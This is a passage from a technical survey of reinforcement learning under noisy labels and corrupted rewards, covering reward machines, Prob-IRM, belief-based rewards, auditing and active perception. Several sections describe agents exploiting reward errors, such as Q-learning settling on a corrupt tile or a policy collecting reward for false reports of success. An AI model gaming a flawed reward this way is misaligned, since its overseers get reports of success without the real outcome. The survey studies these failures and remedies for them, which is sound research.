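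They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best policy would. Their first theorem shows that no policy can guarantee low regret without some assumption about the errors. For any world with true rewards between 0 and 1, there is a second world in which each true reward x becomes 1 − x and the corruption function reverses the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves identically. Its average true rewards per step in the two worlds add up to 1, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. The worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

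Assuming that errors are rare helps surprisingly little. Suppose that at most two states are corrupt, most states have high rewards and the agent can reach any state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent which maximises observed reward may still miss nearly all the available reward. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its long-run regret per step can be 0.99 out of a possible 1. An agent that knows rewards may be corrupt, treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises the expected true reward can do just as badly. After visiting every state, this agent settles on the one that looks best, but it would observe the same rewards in another possible world where that state is corrupt and nearly worthless, so it cannot tell which world it is in.

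They also ran simulations on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Between one and four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The table shows the average rewards after a million steps, over 100 runs.

| Agent | Observed, one goal | True, one goal | Observed, four goals | True, four goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
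| Softmax Q-learning | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Q-learning found the corrupt tile and stayed there. Adding goals made no difference, because the corrupt tile still looked slightly better than any of them. Softmax Q-learning, which favours better-looking actions but doesn't always choose them, also spent most of its time on the corrupt tile.

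The quantiliser explores every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. With four goals and one corrupt tile, it should pick a goal four times out of five and average 0.72, which is close to the results. With one goal, it chooses between two tiles and should average 0.45 for any δ between 0.1 and 0.9. The measured values of 0.38 and 0.05 don't fit this prediction well, so the simulations support the method mainly when there are several good options.

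Everitt and colleagues show that the quantiliser's long-run regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/N))² if at most q of N states are corrupt and high rewards are common enough. With one corrupt state in a thousand, this bound is about 0.06. They assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, and leave hidden states as an open question. That open case includes an agent that follows a reward machine without exact labels, because it cannot see the task state.

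### Rewards for a rise in belief

An agent with a task-state belief can also earn rewards from the belief itself, as in the method of Parac and colleagues, where each step earns the increase in the agent's belief that it has completed the task. Over an episode these increases add up. If bₜ is the belief at time t, then before discounting

(b₁ − b₀) + (b₂ − b₁) + … + (b_T − b_{T−1}) = b_T − b₀.

The agent's total reward is therefore its final belief minus a constant. If that belief is the correct probability of success given the agent's history, its average over all histories is the true success rate, so the reward ranks all policies correctly.

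When the rewards also come from the model, an inflated belief can make waiting more rewarding than doing the task. In Kitchen, after a robot spends ten steps outside the kitchen, IBU's probability that all three chores are done rises to 0.95. A robot that waited there and left would receive a reward of about 0.95, compared with 0.80 for going in and doing the chores, although its true reward would average only 0.04. This is an inference from the formulas, since Li and colleagues trained on true rewards.

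Parac and colleagues use the same update as IBU and make three assumptions, none of which rules out the fault:

- Each proposition depends only on its own sensor's output. This concerns a single step and does not make repeated readings of the same place independent.
- The agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. Their algorithm uses this knowledge to end episodes and to decide when to learn a new reward machine, but it still computes the policy's rewards from the belief.
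- Success is worth 1, failure −1 and everything else 0. This gives the rewards their simple form but doesn't make the belief correct.

They acknowledge that repeated looks inflate the belief, but report that this had minimal practical effect in their experiments. This may be because the robot soon stops gaining from extra looks. In the noisiest setting of the coffee task, a detection means coffee with probability 0.8. IBU raises this to 0.96 after a second look and 0.992 after a third. With a discount factor of 0.99, each extra step reduces the later reward by 1%. A robot at a real coffee machine therefore gains from two extra looks but not from a third extra one, so it wastes two steps and still completes the task.

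Waiting in an empty cell for false alarms would be worse for the task, but it earns little reward. On a map with two machines in 108 cells, a detection implies a 0.8 probability that the robot is at a machine only if the sensor's false-positive rate is about 0.005 per step. At that rate, the robot would wait more than 200 steps on average for a false alarm, and discounting would reduce the reward to about 12% of its value. Walking to a machine takes about 20 steps and preserves over 80%. Waiting could earn more than walking if the sensor gave more false alarms or the machine were harder to reach.

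False belief did cause one visible problem by ending episodes too early. The algorithm ends an episode when the agent's belief that the task is over reaches 0.5, and small errors accumulated to that level when Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors noisy. In that test, agents with a correct hand-made machine did worse than agents with a learned one.

If the true outcome is known at the end, the designer can fix this by replacing the last belief b_T with 1 for success or 0 for failure. The total is then the true outcome minus b₀, so an agent that earned 0.95 by waiting loses it on the last step. The earlier rewards still guide learning but no longer determine the agent's total.

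### Learned meanings as rewards

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* shows why designers accept these risks. Its learned symbols reward partial progress as well as completion, so agents can solve tasks in which they would otherwise succeed too rarely to learn. On such tasks, the method interpreted and carried out new instructions better than a model that learned to map whole instructions directly to behaviour.

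Learning symbols separately also makes errors easier to find. A designer can measure the two error rates of "the drawer is open" once and use them for every task that involves the drawer being open, whereas a model that judges whole instructions needs a new test for each instruction. The weakness is that the small set of recordings was made before the policy existed, so it may contain few examples of the situations that training will produce. An error in one symbol also affects every task that uses it.

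The robot experiments of Parac and Ardon show that average error rates can predict little about how well agents perform. Gemma's judgement of whether the window was open has a slope of only 0.10. Yet agents rewarded by Gemma's labels opened the drawer and the window as well as agents rewarded by true labels, and were much worse at closing both. If opening and closing the window both relied on this judgement, the quality of the labels probably differed between the images that the two policies reached.

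### Why studies disagree about tolerance to noise

How much noise an agent can tolerate depends on how the noise arises. Wang and colleagues draw each error at random from fixed probabilities, so the errors average out and a designer can correct for them. Rarer errors did far more damage in the simulations of Everitt and colleagues. Only one tile in 25 gave a wrong reward, but it did so every time, and Q-learning lost 99% of the true reward it could have earned.

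Parac and colleagues tested both random and repeated errors on the coffee task. When one sensor made random errors, their agents performed as well as agents given a hand-made reward machine. They then replaced the sensors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. These classifiers repeat their errors because they always give the same answer for the same observation. With them, both groups of agents settled on clearly suboptimal behaviour. The comparison is confounded because the classifiers also made errors about more propositions. Their average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the obstacles to avoid.

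A verifier for a language model can make random or systematic errors. A tired human marker's errors may be close to random. A fixed set of tests makes systematic errors, and we can learn little about these from an experiment that flips correct marks at random.

### What the remedies need

| Remedy | What the designer needs | Effect on random errors | Effect on errors that the policy can exploit |
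|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting the error rates | A labelled sample | Restores the true scale | None |
| A stricter threshold | A model that returns scores | Speeds up learning when success is rare | Helps if the false reports have low scores |
| Auditing random attempts | True outcomes for a small share, throughout training | Removes the bias | Removes the bias |
| Retraining the model | Labels for the policy's own episodes at several stages | Reduces them | Closes the gaps found so far |
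| Combining models | A second model with different errors | Fewer false positives | Helps unless both models fail together |
| Quantilising | Many different ways to succeed | None | Limits the loss |

A stricter threshold can improve the rewards even if it makes the model less accurate. Suppose it lowers the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.01 but raises the false-negative rate from 0.2 to 0.5. Balanced accuracy falls from 0.85 to 0.745, but distinguishing a success rate of 0.05 from one of 0.10 takes about 590 attempts instead of 840. Later in training, when most attempts succeed, the looser threshold is better. Penalizing false reports more heavily when training the model has a similar effect.

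Auditing is the most general remedy. The designer picks a random share f of attempts and finds out whether each really succeeded. The reward for an attempt that isn't audited is the model's report m. For an audited attempt with true outcome y, it is

m + (y − m)/f.

Because an audit happens with probability f, the average reward is m + (y − m) = y for any pattern of errors. With f = 0.05, a false report of success earns 1 if it is not audited and −19 if it is. The policy that scored 0.90 without ever succeeding now earns 0 on average. The audits must be random, and the policy must have no way to tell which attempts will be audited.

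With an accurate model, the designer needs fewer audits to compare policies. Using true outcomes alone, distinguishing a success rate of 0.8 from one of 0.6 takes about 40 audits per policy. If the designer audits 5% of attempts, the formula reduces this to only about 34 when the model's error rates are 0.1 and 0.2, but to about 12 when both are 0.05. The remaining audits are still useful because they can show that the model is rewarding failures. If half of the rewarded attempts are failures, five random checks of rewarded attempts will find at least one failure 97% of the time.

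Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check a corrupt reward against. They prove that an agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be reliable or from more than 2q different states, of which at most q are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote is always right. An assay of the ore at the depot is an example of a reliable source. Five cameras would meet the second condition if at most two of them could be wrong about the same attempt.

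Retraining the model works best on the policy's own episodes because they contain the errors the policy exploits. If a situation occurs in 1% of random episodes, 1,000 labelled episodes contain about ten examples of it. Once the policy has learned to exploit the situation, nearly every labelled episode is an example. But the retrained model may have another weakness that the policy can learn to exploit with further training, so the designer has to repeat the process. The old examples should stay in the training set, or the model may repeat its earlier mistakes.

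Two models can be combined by giving a reward only when both report success. Suppose each has a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, and their errors are independent. In the situation where the first model wrongly reports success 90% of the time, the second does so only 10% of the time, so the useless policy's score falls from 0.90 to 0.09. The policy with a success rate of 0.8 now scores much higher, at 0.51. However, independent errors are difficult to get. The majority vote that Navasardyan and colleagues tried gained very little, which suggests that their models often failed on the same recordings. A force sensor that registers contact would probably help more than another model that looks at the same images.

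## Learning the task's structure from noisy labels

In the methods so far, someone writes the reward machine, and the agent is unsure only about the labels. But people can often judge a finished attempt even when they can't list the steps that lead to success. The agent then has to infer the machine from its own episodes. Each episode provides an outcome and a trace, the sequence of labels along the way.

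When the labels are exact, the usual approach is to look for the smallest machine that gives every trace the right outcome. ISA, a method that Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues published in 2021, starts with few states and adds one whenever no machine fits all the traces. If a later trace contradicts the machine, ISA learns a new one. This approach works badly when some labels are wrong.

### Why an exact fit fails

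A single wrong label can make an exact fit impossible. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example on a grid with two rows of five cells. A robot must take coffee from the second cell of the top row to the office in the fourth cell of the bottom row, while avoiding obstacles in the second and third cells of that row. The sensor's only mistake is to report an obstacle in the fourth cell of the top row.

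Suppose the robot moves along the top row to the third cell. From there it can go right and then down to the office, which earns 1, or down through a real obstacle and then right, which earns 0. Both routes produce the same labels: nothing, coffee, nothing, obstacle, office. A reward machine reads only the labels, so no machine can give both routes the correct reward. (In the paper, the second route crosses both obstacles. Here it crosses one, so that the two sequences match exactly.)

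Other errors are harmless. For example, if the task accepts either coffee or water and the sensor reports water as coffee, a machine that accepts only coffee still fits every trace.

Random errors cause contradictions too. If the sensor misses the coffee, a successful robot leaves the trace "office", and so does a robot that never fetched any coffee. When the traces do not contradict each other, an exact method can still fit them by adding states and edges for errors that will never recur. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes the same two results when rewards are noisy: either no machine fits, or the machine becomes very large.

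### How Prob-IRM learns a machine

Prob-IRM (probabilistic induction of reward machines) accepts a machine that gets some traces wrong, but penalizes it for each error. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* introduced the method in 2024. That version stored action values in a table, so it had to round the agent's beliefs. In 2026, Parac and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network trained by PPO, so the method also works in continuous environments.

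During an episode, the agent records a probability for every proposition at every step, and whether the episode ended in success, in failure (for example, by hitting a decoration in the office), or without finishing the task. The program that learns the machine needs definite labels, so Prob-IRM draws ten concrete traces from each recorded one, using the recorded probabilities to decide at random whether each proposition was true at each step. It then removes empty labels and merges consecutive identical labels, so only the order of events remains.

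Suppose a robot fetches coffee and delivers it. Each sensor fires once, and each detection is correct with probability 0.8. If all other probabilities are negligible, the concrete traces have these probabilities:

| Concrete trace | Probability |
|---|---|
| Coffee, office | 0.64 |
| Coffee | 0.16 |
| Office | 0.16 |
| Nothing | 0.04 |

All of them count as examples of success because the episode succeeded. Prob-IRM also uses the beginnings of finished traces as examples of unfinished tasks. From "coffee, office" it takes "coffee" as an unfinished example, which contradicts the second row of the table. The examples are therefore inconsistent by design, and their weights determine which ones matter.

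The weight of an example is its penalty, the cost to a machine that gets it wrong:

penalty = (k + 0.25k′) / n.

Here k is how often the concrete trace was drawn, k′ is how often the same trace appears among examples generated from the current machine, and n is the number of examples with the same outcome. Dividing by n stops the most common outcome from dominating. An untrained robot hits decorations much more often than it delivers coffee. When Parac and colleagues didn't divide by n, the first machines they learned only described how to avoid decorations.

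The examples from the current machine preserve knowledge that new episodes no longer provide. A trained policy nearly always takes the same route, so other valid routes become rare and begin to look like noise. In the hardest task with moving balls, described below, these examples made learning much faster.

A logic-learning system called ILASP then searches for a machine with at most ten states. It minimises

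score = length of the machine's rules + total penalty of the examples it gets wrong.

If an extra edge adds 6 to the length, ILASP includes it only when this reduces the total penalty by more than 6. With infinite penalties, every example would have to fit, and the method would reduce to ISA. In a task with coffee and mail, Parac and colleagues found that penalties totalling 100 or 200 produced machines too simple to solve the task reliably. They chose a total of 3,200. Larger totals generally improved performance but made it vary more between runs.

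### Training the policy and testing the machine

The agent tracks its progress through the learned machine with the same update as IBU. The policy receives the current observation and the task-state belief. If A is the machine's success state and F its failure state, the reward for a step is

[bₜ₊₁(A) − bₜ(A)] − [bₜ₊₁(F) − bₜ(F)],

which is the reward for a rise in belief described earlier, less any rise in the belief in failure.

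Prob-IRM adds a bonus for partial progress. Each task state u has a potential Φ(u), which is the number of states in the machine minus the fewest edges between u and success. The potential of a belief b is the average of these potentials weighted by b, Φ(b) = Σ b(u)Φ(u), and the bonus for a step is γΦ(bₜ₊₁) − Φ(bₜ).

Suppose a coffee machine has four states: no coffee, has coffee, success and failure. The first three have potentials of 2, 3 and 4. If a detection raises the belief in "has coffee" from 0 to 0.65, the average potential rises from 2 to 2.65. With γ = 0.99, the bonus is about 0.62.

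This bonus depends on details of the machine. The handcrafted machine for the coffee task also has an edge directly from "no coffee" to success, for cases where the coffee and the office are in the same cell. That edge raises the potential of "no coffee" to 3, so the bonus for finding the coffee is about −0.03. In experiments on this task, the bonuses made learning faster and raised returns slightly, although agents without them reached a similar level.

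After each episode, Prob-IRM compares the agent's final belief with the true outcome, which is success, failure or an unfinished task. The error is the cross-entropy, which here is −ln p, where p is the probability the agent gave to the true outcome. Prob-IRM learns a new machine when the average error since it learned the last one exceeds 0.6. This threshold corresponds to a typical p of about 0.55.

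Even a correct machine can fail this test. A successful episode that depends on two detections, each correct with probability 0.8, gives p = 0.64 and an error of 0.45. With three such detections, p is 0.51 and the error is 0.67. Parac and colleagues therefore require a minimum number of episodes between tests and replace a machine only if the new one scores better. With these safeguards, thresholds between 0 and 2 gave similar results in the task with coffee and mail.

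The test also provides an outside check on rewards based on beliefs. If false alarms raise a robot's belief in success to 0.8 and the task is unfinished, the error is 1.6. But the check can only trigger learning a new machine, and cannot repair a faulty sensor or an update that counts the same evidence repeatedly.

### What the method takes as certain

Prob-IRM assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. These outcomes are the only exact data for learning the machine. If a judge accepted deliveries without checking for coffee, many traces containing only "office" would count as successes, and ILASP could drop coffee from the machine. Weighting the examples would not correct this, because the mistake would be common and consistent.

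The designer must also list in advance every proposition needed to determine success. If the office accepted only hot coffee and no proposition described temperature, identical traces would have different outcomes.

### Results in OfficeWorld and WaterWorld

Parac and colleagues tested the method in the small office and in WaterWorld, where the agent controls a ball that moves among twelve others in six colours. They used sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, where confidence is the probability that a detection is correct, not the sensor's accuracy. For coffee, as calculated earlier, a confidence of 0.8 means a false-positive rate of only about 0.005 per step, but a robot that wandered for a full 500-step episode would still get about two false reports.

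The main experiments added noise only to the sensor for the first event the task requires or, in CoffeeMail, to the coffee and mail sensors. The table compares Prob-IRM with ISA, which treated the sensor readings as exact, and with Recurrent PPO, which had memory but no reward machine.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee: coffee, then office | Solved at all levels | Good without noise, much worse with it | Never reliable |
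| CoffeeMail: coffee and mail in any order, then office | Solved at all levels | Good without noise, even worse with it | Failed |
| VisitABCD: four places in order | Solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | Good without noise, failed with it | Failed |
| RGB: touch red, green, blue in order | Solved at all levels | Good without noise, much worse with it | Learned much more slowly |
| RG-B: red before green, blue at any time | Solved at all levels | Worse with noise | Solved, but more slowly |
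| RGBC: red, green, blue, cyan in order | Solved at all levels | Failed even without noise | No progress |

A fourth group of agents used a correct handcrafted machine with the same belief update. Prob-IRM usually reached similar returns but often needed more training, because it had to learn the machine first. The weaker result for VisitABCD at 0.8 came from one particularly difficult set of maps.

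ISA ran out of time on RGBC because the training system collected many contradictory traces before each attempt to learn a machine, which made the learning problem too large. Noise did not cause the failure. An earlier implementation, which checked after every trace, had solved this task.

The comparison with Recurrent PPO is also less general than it looks. Parac and colleagues gave Recurrent PPO a memory of 32 units, the largest size they tried, and chose the training settings on the coffee task alone. A larger memory might do better on the other tasks, but Recurrent PPO failed on the coffee task too, where the settings should have suited it best.

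### Weighted examples or beliefs?

Unlike ISA, Prob-IRM tolerates traces that don't fit and tracks a belief instead of a single task state. Parac and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate these two differences. They added noise to every relevant sensor in the coffee task, at a confidence of 0.8, and used a threshold to turn the probabilities into definite labels. The agents did well with a threshold of 0.7 but learned nothing with a threshold of 0.9, because no detection ever reached 0.9 and so every label was empty.

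The good result at 0.7 suggests that much of Prob-IRM's advantage over ISA comes from weighting the examples. At that threshold, the labels repeat the sensor's readings, as they do for ISA, yet Prob-IRM still found a useful machine. Keeping the probabilities also removes the need to choose a threshold. The experiment covers only one short task, and a sensor with two possible readings is an easy case. Choosing a threshold would be harder with a classifier that returned many different probabilities.

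### When the learned machine beat the correct one

When all the relevant sensors were noisy, agents with learned machines did better than agents with the correct handcrafted one. This was because a rule ended episodes once the belief in success and failure added up to 0.5, and Parac and colleagues explain that the learned machine slowed the build-up of probability in the success state.

False alarms can also make the handcrafted machine stop the robot before it has finished. At a confidence of 0.8, this happens when a false report of coffee is followed by a visit to the office, which puts the belief in success at 0.64. It also happens after a single false report of a decoration, which puts the belief in failure at 0.8.

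The handcrafted machine describes the task correctly, so this result is mainly evidence against the stopping rule. Since the agent is assumed to know when an episode has really ended, a designer could remove the rule and use only the true ending. The experiments did not test this.

### Realistic classifiers and longer tasks

When trained linear classifiers replaced the simulated sensors, agents with learned machines and agents with the handcrafted machine both settled on suboptimal behaviour. The eight classifiers' average F1 scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, and the score for decorations ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 across the ten runs. The learned machines did only slightly worse than the handcrafted one, so the noisy labels hurt performance more than having to learn the machine did.

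Longer tasks cause a different problem. At a confidence of 0.8, Parac and colleagues found that agents did well with up to three places to visit, worse with four and very badly with five. If every required detection has a probability of 0.8, a concrete trace from a successful visit to five places contains all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The other 67% is spread over 31 sequences, each missing at least one place. False alarms further reduce the share of correct traces.

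Learning the machine also takes more computing time as tasks get harder. For the coffee task, ILASP used less than 0.01% of the training time. For VisitABCD at a confidence of 0.8, it used 27% on average and 75% in the worst run.

### Wrong machines that fit the evidence

Some mistakes can occur even with perfect labels. Suppose the only way into the office is through the coffee room. Every robot that reaches the office has passed the coffee machine, so a reward machine that requires only "office" fits all the traces and is shorter than one that also requires "coffee". It gives correct rewards until somebody opens a second door to the office. Parac and colleagues suggest adding examples of traces that the environment cannot produce, but somebody has to decide how long those traces should be.

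Prob-IRM can also switch between two incomplete machines. In one of the paper's examples, a robot succeeds by visiting either A or B, the penalties add up to 10, and each edge adds 6 to a machine's score. If visits to A and B are equally common, each has a penalty of 5. A machine with both edges scores 12, but a machine with only one scores 6 + 5 = 11, so ILASP picks the incomplete one. If that machine accepts only A, further visits to B raise the penalty for leaving out B, and ILASP switches to a machine that accepts only B. More visits to A can then reverse the change.

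In theory this switching could go on forever, whereas ISA is certain to settle on a correct machine when its labels are exact. In practice the switching soon becomes very slow, because old examples stay in the data and each switch needs more new ones than the last. By the hundredth machine in this example, the next switch takes about 500 million new traces.

### Other assumptions about what is noisy

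Other methods make different choices about what has to be exact.

| Method | What may be noisy | What must be exact | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA | Nothing | Labels and outcomes | Tolerance of errors |
| Prob-IRM | Labels | Outcomes | A guarantee of convergence |
| Joint learning with belief updates | Sensor readings | Rewards and the sensor's error rates | Features that change over time |
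| Stochastic reward machines | Rewards, within a known range | Labels | Tolerance of wrong labels |
| Fully learnable neural reward machines | No labels needed | Rewards | Propositions with known meanings |

Verginis and colleagues try to correct the labels before using them to learn a machine. Their agent keeps a probability for every proposition in every cell and updates it by Bayes' rule after each sensor reading. Suppose a sensor detects coffee 80% of the time when it is present and 30% of the time when it is absent. Starting from 0.5, the probability of coffee in a cell rises to 0.995 after eight detections and two misses, or falls to 0.003 after three detections and seven misses.

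This update concerns a lasting fact about a place, so a second reading of the same cell refines the first. IBU instead treats each reading as another chance for the event to have happened. The agent then applies a threshold of 0.5 to its probabilities and looks for a machine that fits the resulting labels exactly. When the probabilities have changed enough, it discards the machine, the stored traces and the learned action values, and starts again.

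The agent provably learns the best policy eventually if the thresholded labels are right in every cell after some point and each episode is long enough. Each episode must have at least 2^(N+1) × (K + 1) − 1 steps, where N is the number of cells and K is the number of states in the true machine. This minimum is 10,239 steps for the ten-cell office and a four-state machine. For an office with 108 cells it is more than 10³³, so the proof is little help in estimating practical training times.

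Learning was much faster in the experiments, which used floor plans of real houses and episodes of at most 1,000 steps. The agent had to go to a bedroom or office and then to the kitchen. It needed a similar number of steps to learn whether its sensor's error rates came from a trained network or from random draws. When Verginis and colleagues switched off the belief updates, the search for a machine took so long on 12 of the 75 floor plans that they had to leave those out, as expected when an exact method has wrong labels that never improve.

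However, the simulated readings always followed the error rates that the agent assumed. A real classifier may make the same mistake at every visit. If the sensor in the coffee example reports coffee in an empty cell ten times in a row, the agent's probability of coffee there rises to 0.99995. The method also needs distinct places that the agent can revisit and that keep the same features, so it would not suit WaterWorld, where everything moves.

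Corazza and colleagues assume exact labels but allow noisy rewards. In their mining example, an agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and take the ore to a market. The reward is about 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, but it varies from one delivery to the next. An ordinary reward machine has a fixed reward on each edge, so every new value contradicts it. A stochastic reward machine allows for this variation by using a probability distribution on each edge.

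To learn such a machine, the agent needs to know ε, the largest possible distance between a reward and the middle of its range. A trace is consistent with a machine if every reward in the trace lies within ε of the average reward on the corresponding edge. The agent only needs to find the right averages, because two machines with the same average rewards have the same best policy. Corazza and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to that policy in the limit.

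The proof requires the noise to be small enough that any two reward distributions that fit into one interval of width 2ε have the same average. Market prices can meet this condition, but false reports of success cannot. If a success detector sometimes gives 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, both kinds of attempt have rewards between 0 and 1, so ε is 0.5. The two distributions then fit into the same interval although their averages differ, which makes the method unsuitable for learning from an unreliable detector.

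*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* requires the least from the designer. It jointly trains a network that turns observations into symbols and a state machine that takes those symbols as input. The designer doesn't have to list the propositions or label any images, but the learned symbols have no names. Swapping two symbols in both the network's output and the machine's edges leaves every predicted reward unchanged. With five symbols, there are therefore at least 120 equivalent solutions, and reward data cannot determine which symbol means "coffee". As with the swapped pickaxe and gem, this matters only if a designer wants to reuse a symbol in another task or measure its error rate.

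## Acting under doubt: looking again, asking and holding back

Even an agent with a sound belief about its progress can be unsure what to do next. It can then gather more evidence, ask a person or avoid the riskiest actions. All three have drawbacks, usually delay, so the agent should use them only when its doubt could lead to a serious mistake.

### What a look is worth

A car at a junction can cross at once or stop and look at the light first. Crossing at once gives a reward of 0.1 for the time saved, but running a red light carries a penalty of 1. If the light is red with probability p, the expected reward for crossing at once is 0.1 − p. The reward for stopping to look is 0, because the car gives up the time saving but never runs the light. Crossing at once is therefore better only if p is below 0.1. With p = 0.4, its expected reward is −0.3, so the car should look first.

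With a threshold of 0.5, the car crosses because the light is probably not red. The threshold should instead be the saving from crossing without looking, divided by the penalty for running a red light. If the saving is 0.1 and the penalty is 10, the car should cross without looking only when p, the probability that the light is red, is below 0.01.

The value of information is the expected return of an agent that observes first and then takes the best action, minus the expected return of the best action without the observation. If b is the current belief and b′ is the belief after the observation, this is

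E[max V(a; b′)] − max V(a; b),

where each maximum is over actions a and E averages over what the agent might observe. If the beliefs are correct, this value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it has seen. A look is worth taking if its value exceeds its cost.

Suppose the car can also glance at the light without slowing down, then decide whether to cross or stop. Without the glance, its best option is to stop, which is worth 0. The table shows what the glance adds when p is 0.4.

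| Sensitivity and specificity of the glance | Probability of red after "not red" | Best action after "not red" | Value of the glance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | Cross | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | Cross | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | Stop and look | 0 |

The least accurate glance can lower the probability of red from 0.4 to 0.14, but it is worthless because the car stops whatever the glance shows.

A policy that trains on true rewards doesn't need to calculate any of this. It can learn when looking increases its reward, as it would for any other action. But its inputs have to express doubt, and naive tracking cannot do that. This helps to explain why agents that used naive tracking reversed through the junction in Traffic Light.

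### When a second look helps

One detection by a sensor with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 multiplies the odds that a feature is present by 9, which raises an even chance to a probability of 0.90. A second detection with independent error multiplies the odds by 9 again, to 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. If the second look only repeats the same error-prone view, it is bound to agree with the first, so the probability stays at 0.90.

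Most second looks are only partly independent of the first. If the second reading copies the first half of the time and is otherwise independent, two detections give a probability of 0.94. A designer can estimate the overlap by taking labelled cases in which the first look was wrong and counting how often the second was wrong too. For this sensor, that would be 10% of those cases if the errors were independent, and 55% if half of the second readings were copies.

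The cause of an error determines whether the agent should change its viewpoint, its sensor or its model. If a truck hides the traffic light, the car has to move or wait. If glare washes out the camera's image, a different kind of sensor may help. In both cases, another model can't recover what the picture doesn't show. If the picture is clear but the classifier was never trained on pyrite, a different model might recognise it.

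Agents can observe some facts only under particular conditions. In an example from *Learning to Act for Perceiving in Partially Unknown Environments*, a robot has to turn on the light and look from above to see whether a cup is full of coffee. The paper presents a method that lets agents learn these conditions when they do not know them in advance, and plan how to bring them about.

### Looking where the task needs it

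Active perception means choosing actions for what they will reveal. *Active Semantic Perception* (2025) lists three requirements: a map that summarises past observations, a way to predict new ones, and a planner that picks the movements expected to yield the most information. It makes the predictions with a language model, which generates plausible layouts for the parts of a building the robot has not seen.

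Information gain is not the same as value, however. A robot looking for coffee could learn a great deal by counting the books on a shelf. Ghasemi, Bulgur and Topcu (2020), in *Task-Oriented Active Perception and Planning in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*, designed an agent that looks only for facts that affect the next stage of its task. The agent knows how its actions move it around, but not what each place contains. It keeps a probability for every proposition in every place. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a survey, describes the loop that the agent repeats:

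1. The agent takes sensor readings and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. The sensor's error rates may depend on where the agent stands and which place it observes.
2. If the probabilities have hardly changed, the agent keeps its plan and takes the next step.
3. Otherwise, it assumes the most likely map, using a threshold of 0.5 for each proposition, and computes the plan with the highest chance of success on that map.
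4. It then draws many complete maps at random from its probabilities and averages the plan's chance of success over them. The risk is the difference between this average and the chance of success on the most likely map.
5. If the risk is too high, the agent searches for a short sequence of actions that would reduce its uncertainty about the relevant propositions. The search also favours sequences that leave the task state unchanged and let the agent return to where it started.

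The fourth step catches errors that the threshold hides. Suppose the planned route crosses five cells, each with an independent 0.1 chance of containing an obstacle. The most likely map has no obstacles, so the plan looks certain to succeed. On the random maps, it succeeds only 59% of the time, so the risk is 0.41.

Drawing complete maps also avoids the error that IBU makes with repeated judgements, because on each map a cell either contains gold or doesn't, however often the robot digs there.

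The time needed to calculate the average exactly grows exponentially with the number of uncertain labels. An estimate from N random maps is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²), so 185 maps are enough to keep the error below 0.1 with 95% confidence. In a test with 64 places, the estimate settled after about 20 maps.

Ghasemi and colleagues compared several versions of the agent in a simulated world of 64 places, where it had to reach a target and avoid obstacles, all placed at random.

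| Version | Success | Average steps | Average number of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge only | 0% | 50 | 1 |
| Latest reading only, new plan at every step | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Bayesian updating, new plan at every step | 84% | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| The same, with active perception | 92% | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Bayesian updating, new plan only after a large change | 80% | 22.8 | 14.8 |
| The same, with active perception | 86% | 22.6 | 14.6 |

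Most of the gain came from remembering and combining readings. Active perception added 6 to 8 percentage points without lengthening the runs, despite the detours. This effect is modest, and separating 84% from 92% by two standard errors takes about 130 runs of each version.

The method, like the Bayesian updating of Verginis and colleagues, treats two readings of a cell from the same spot as independent evidence. If a classifier kept making the same mistake from that spot, the estimated risk would fall and the agent would stop looking.

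### Learning when to query

If each query can add a false belief, an agent may do better by consulting its model less often. *Reinforcement Learning of Action and Query Policies with LTL Instructions* (Hatanaka, Yamashina and Matsubara, 2023) trains agents with two policies. The action policy moves the agent, and the query policy decides at each step whether to consult an event detector. The agent updates its belief about the task only when it queries, using the same formula as IBU.

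The main test used a seven-by-seven grid and over 197 million possible tasks. Each task offered a risky route and a safe one. The risky route went through a special cell where either event a or event b occurred, and what the agent had to do next depended on which. The safe route avoided that cell. In half of the episodes, the detector identified the event correctly 95% of the time. In the other half, it gave each event a probability of 0.5. The agent didn't know which detector it had, but it could find out by visiting the special cell and querying the detector.

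Finishing by the safe route gave a reward of 1, and finishing by the risky route gave 1.4. Before discounting, the risky route's expected reward is 0.95 × 1.4 = 1.33 with the good detector and 0.7 with the useless one. An agent that always takes the risky route averages about 1.02, and one that always takes the safe route gets 1. An agent that checks the detector and then picks the better route averages about 1.17, so checking adds about 0.15 over always taking the risky route.

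Hatanaka and colleagues also made needless queries harmful by giving each query in an empty cell a 10% chance of ending the task in failure. The table shows the results of 1,000 test episodes for each of 15 random seeds. The "right route" is the risky one when the detector is good and the safe one when it is useless.

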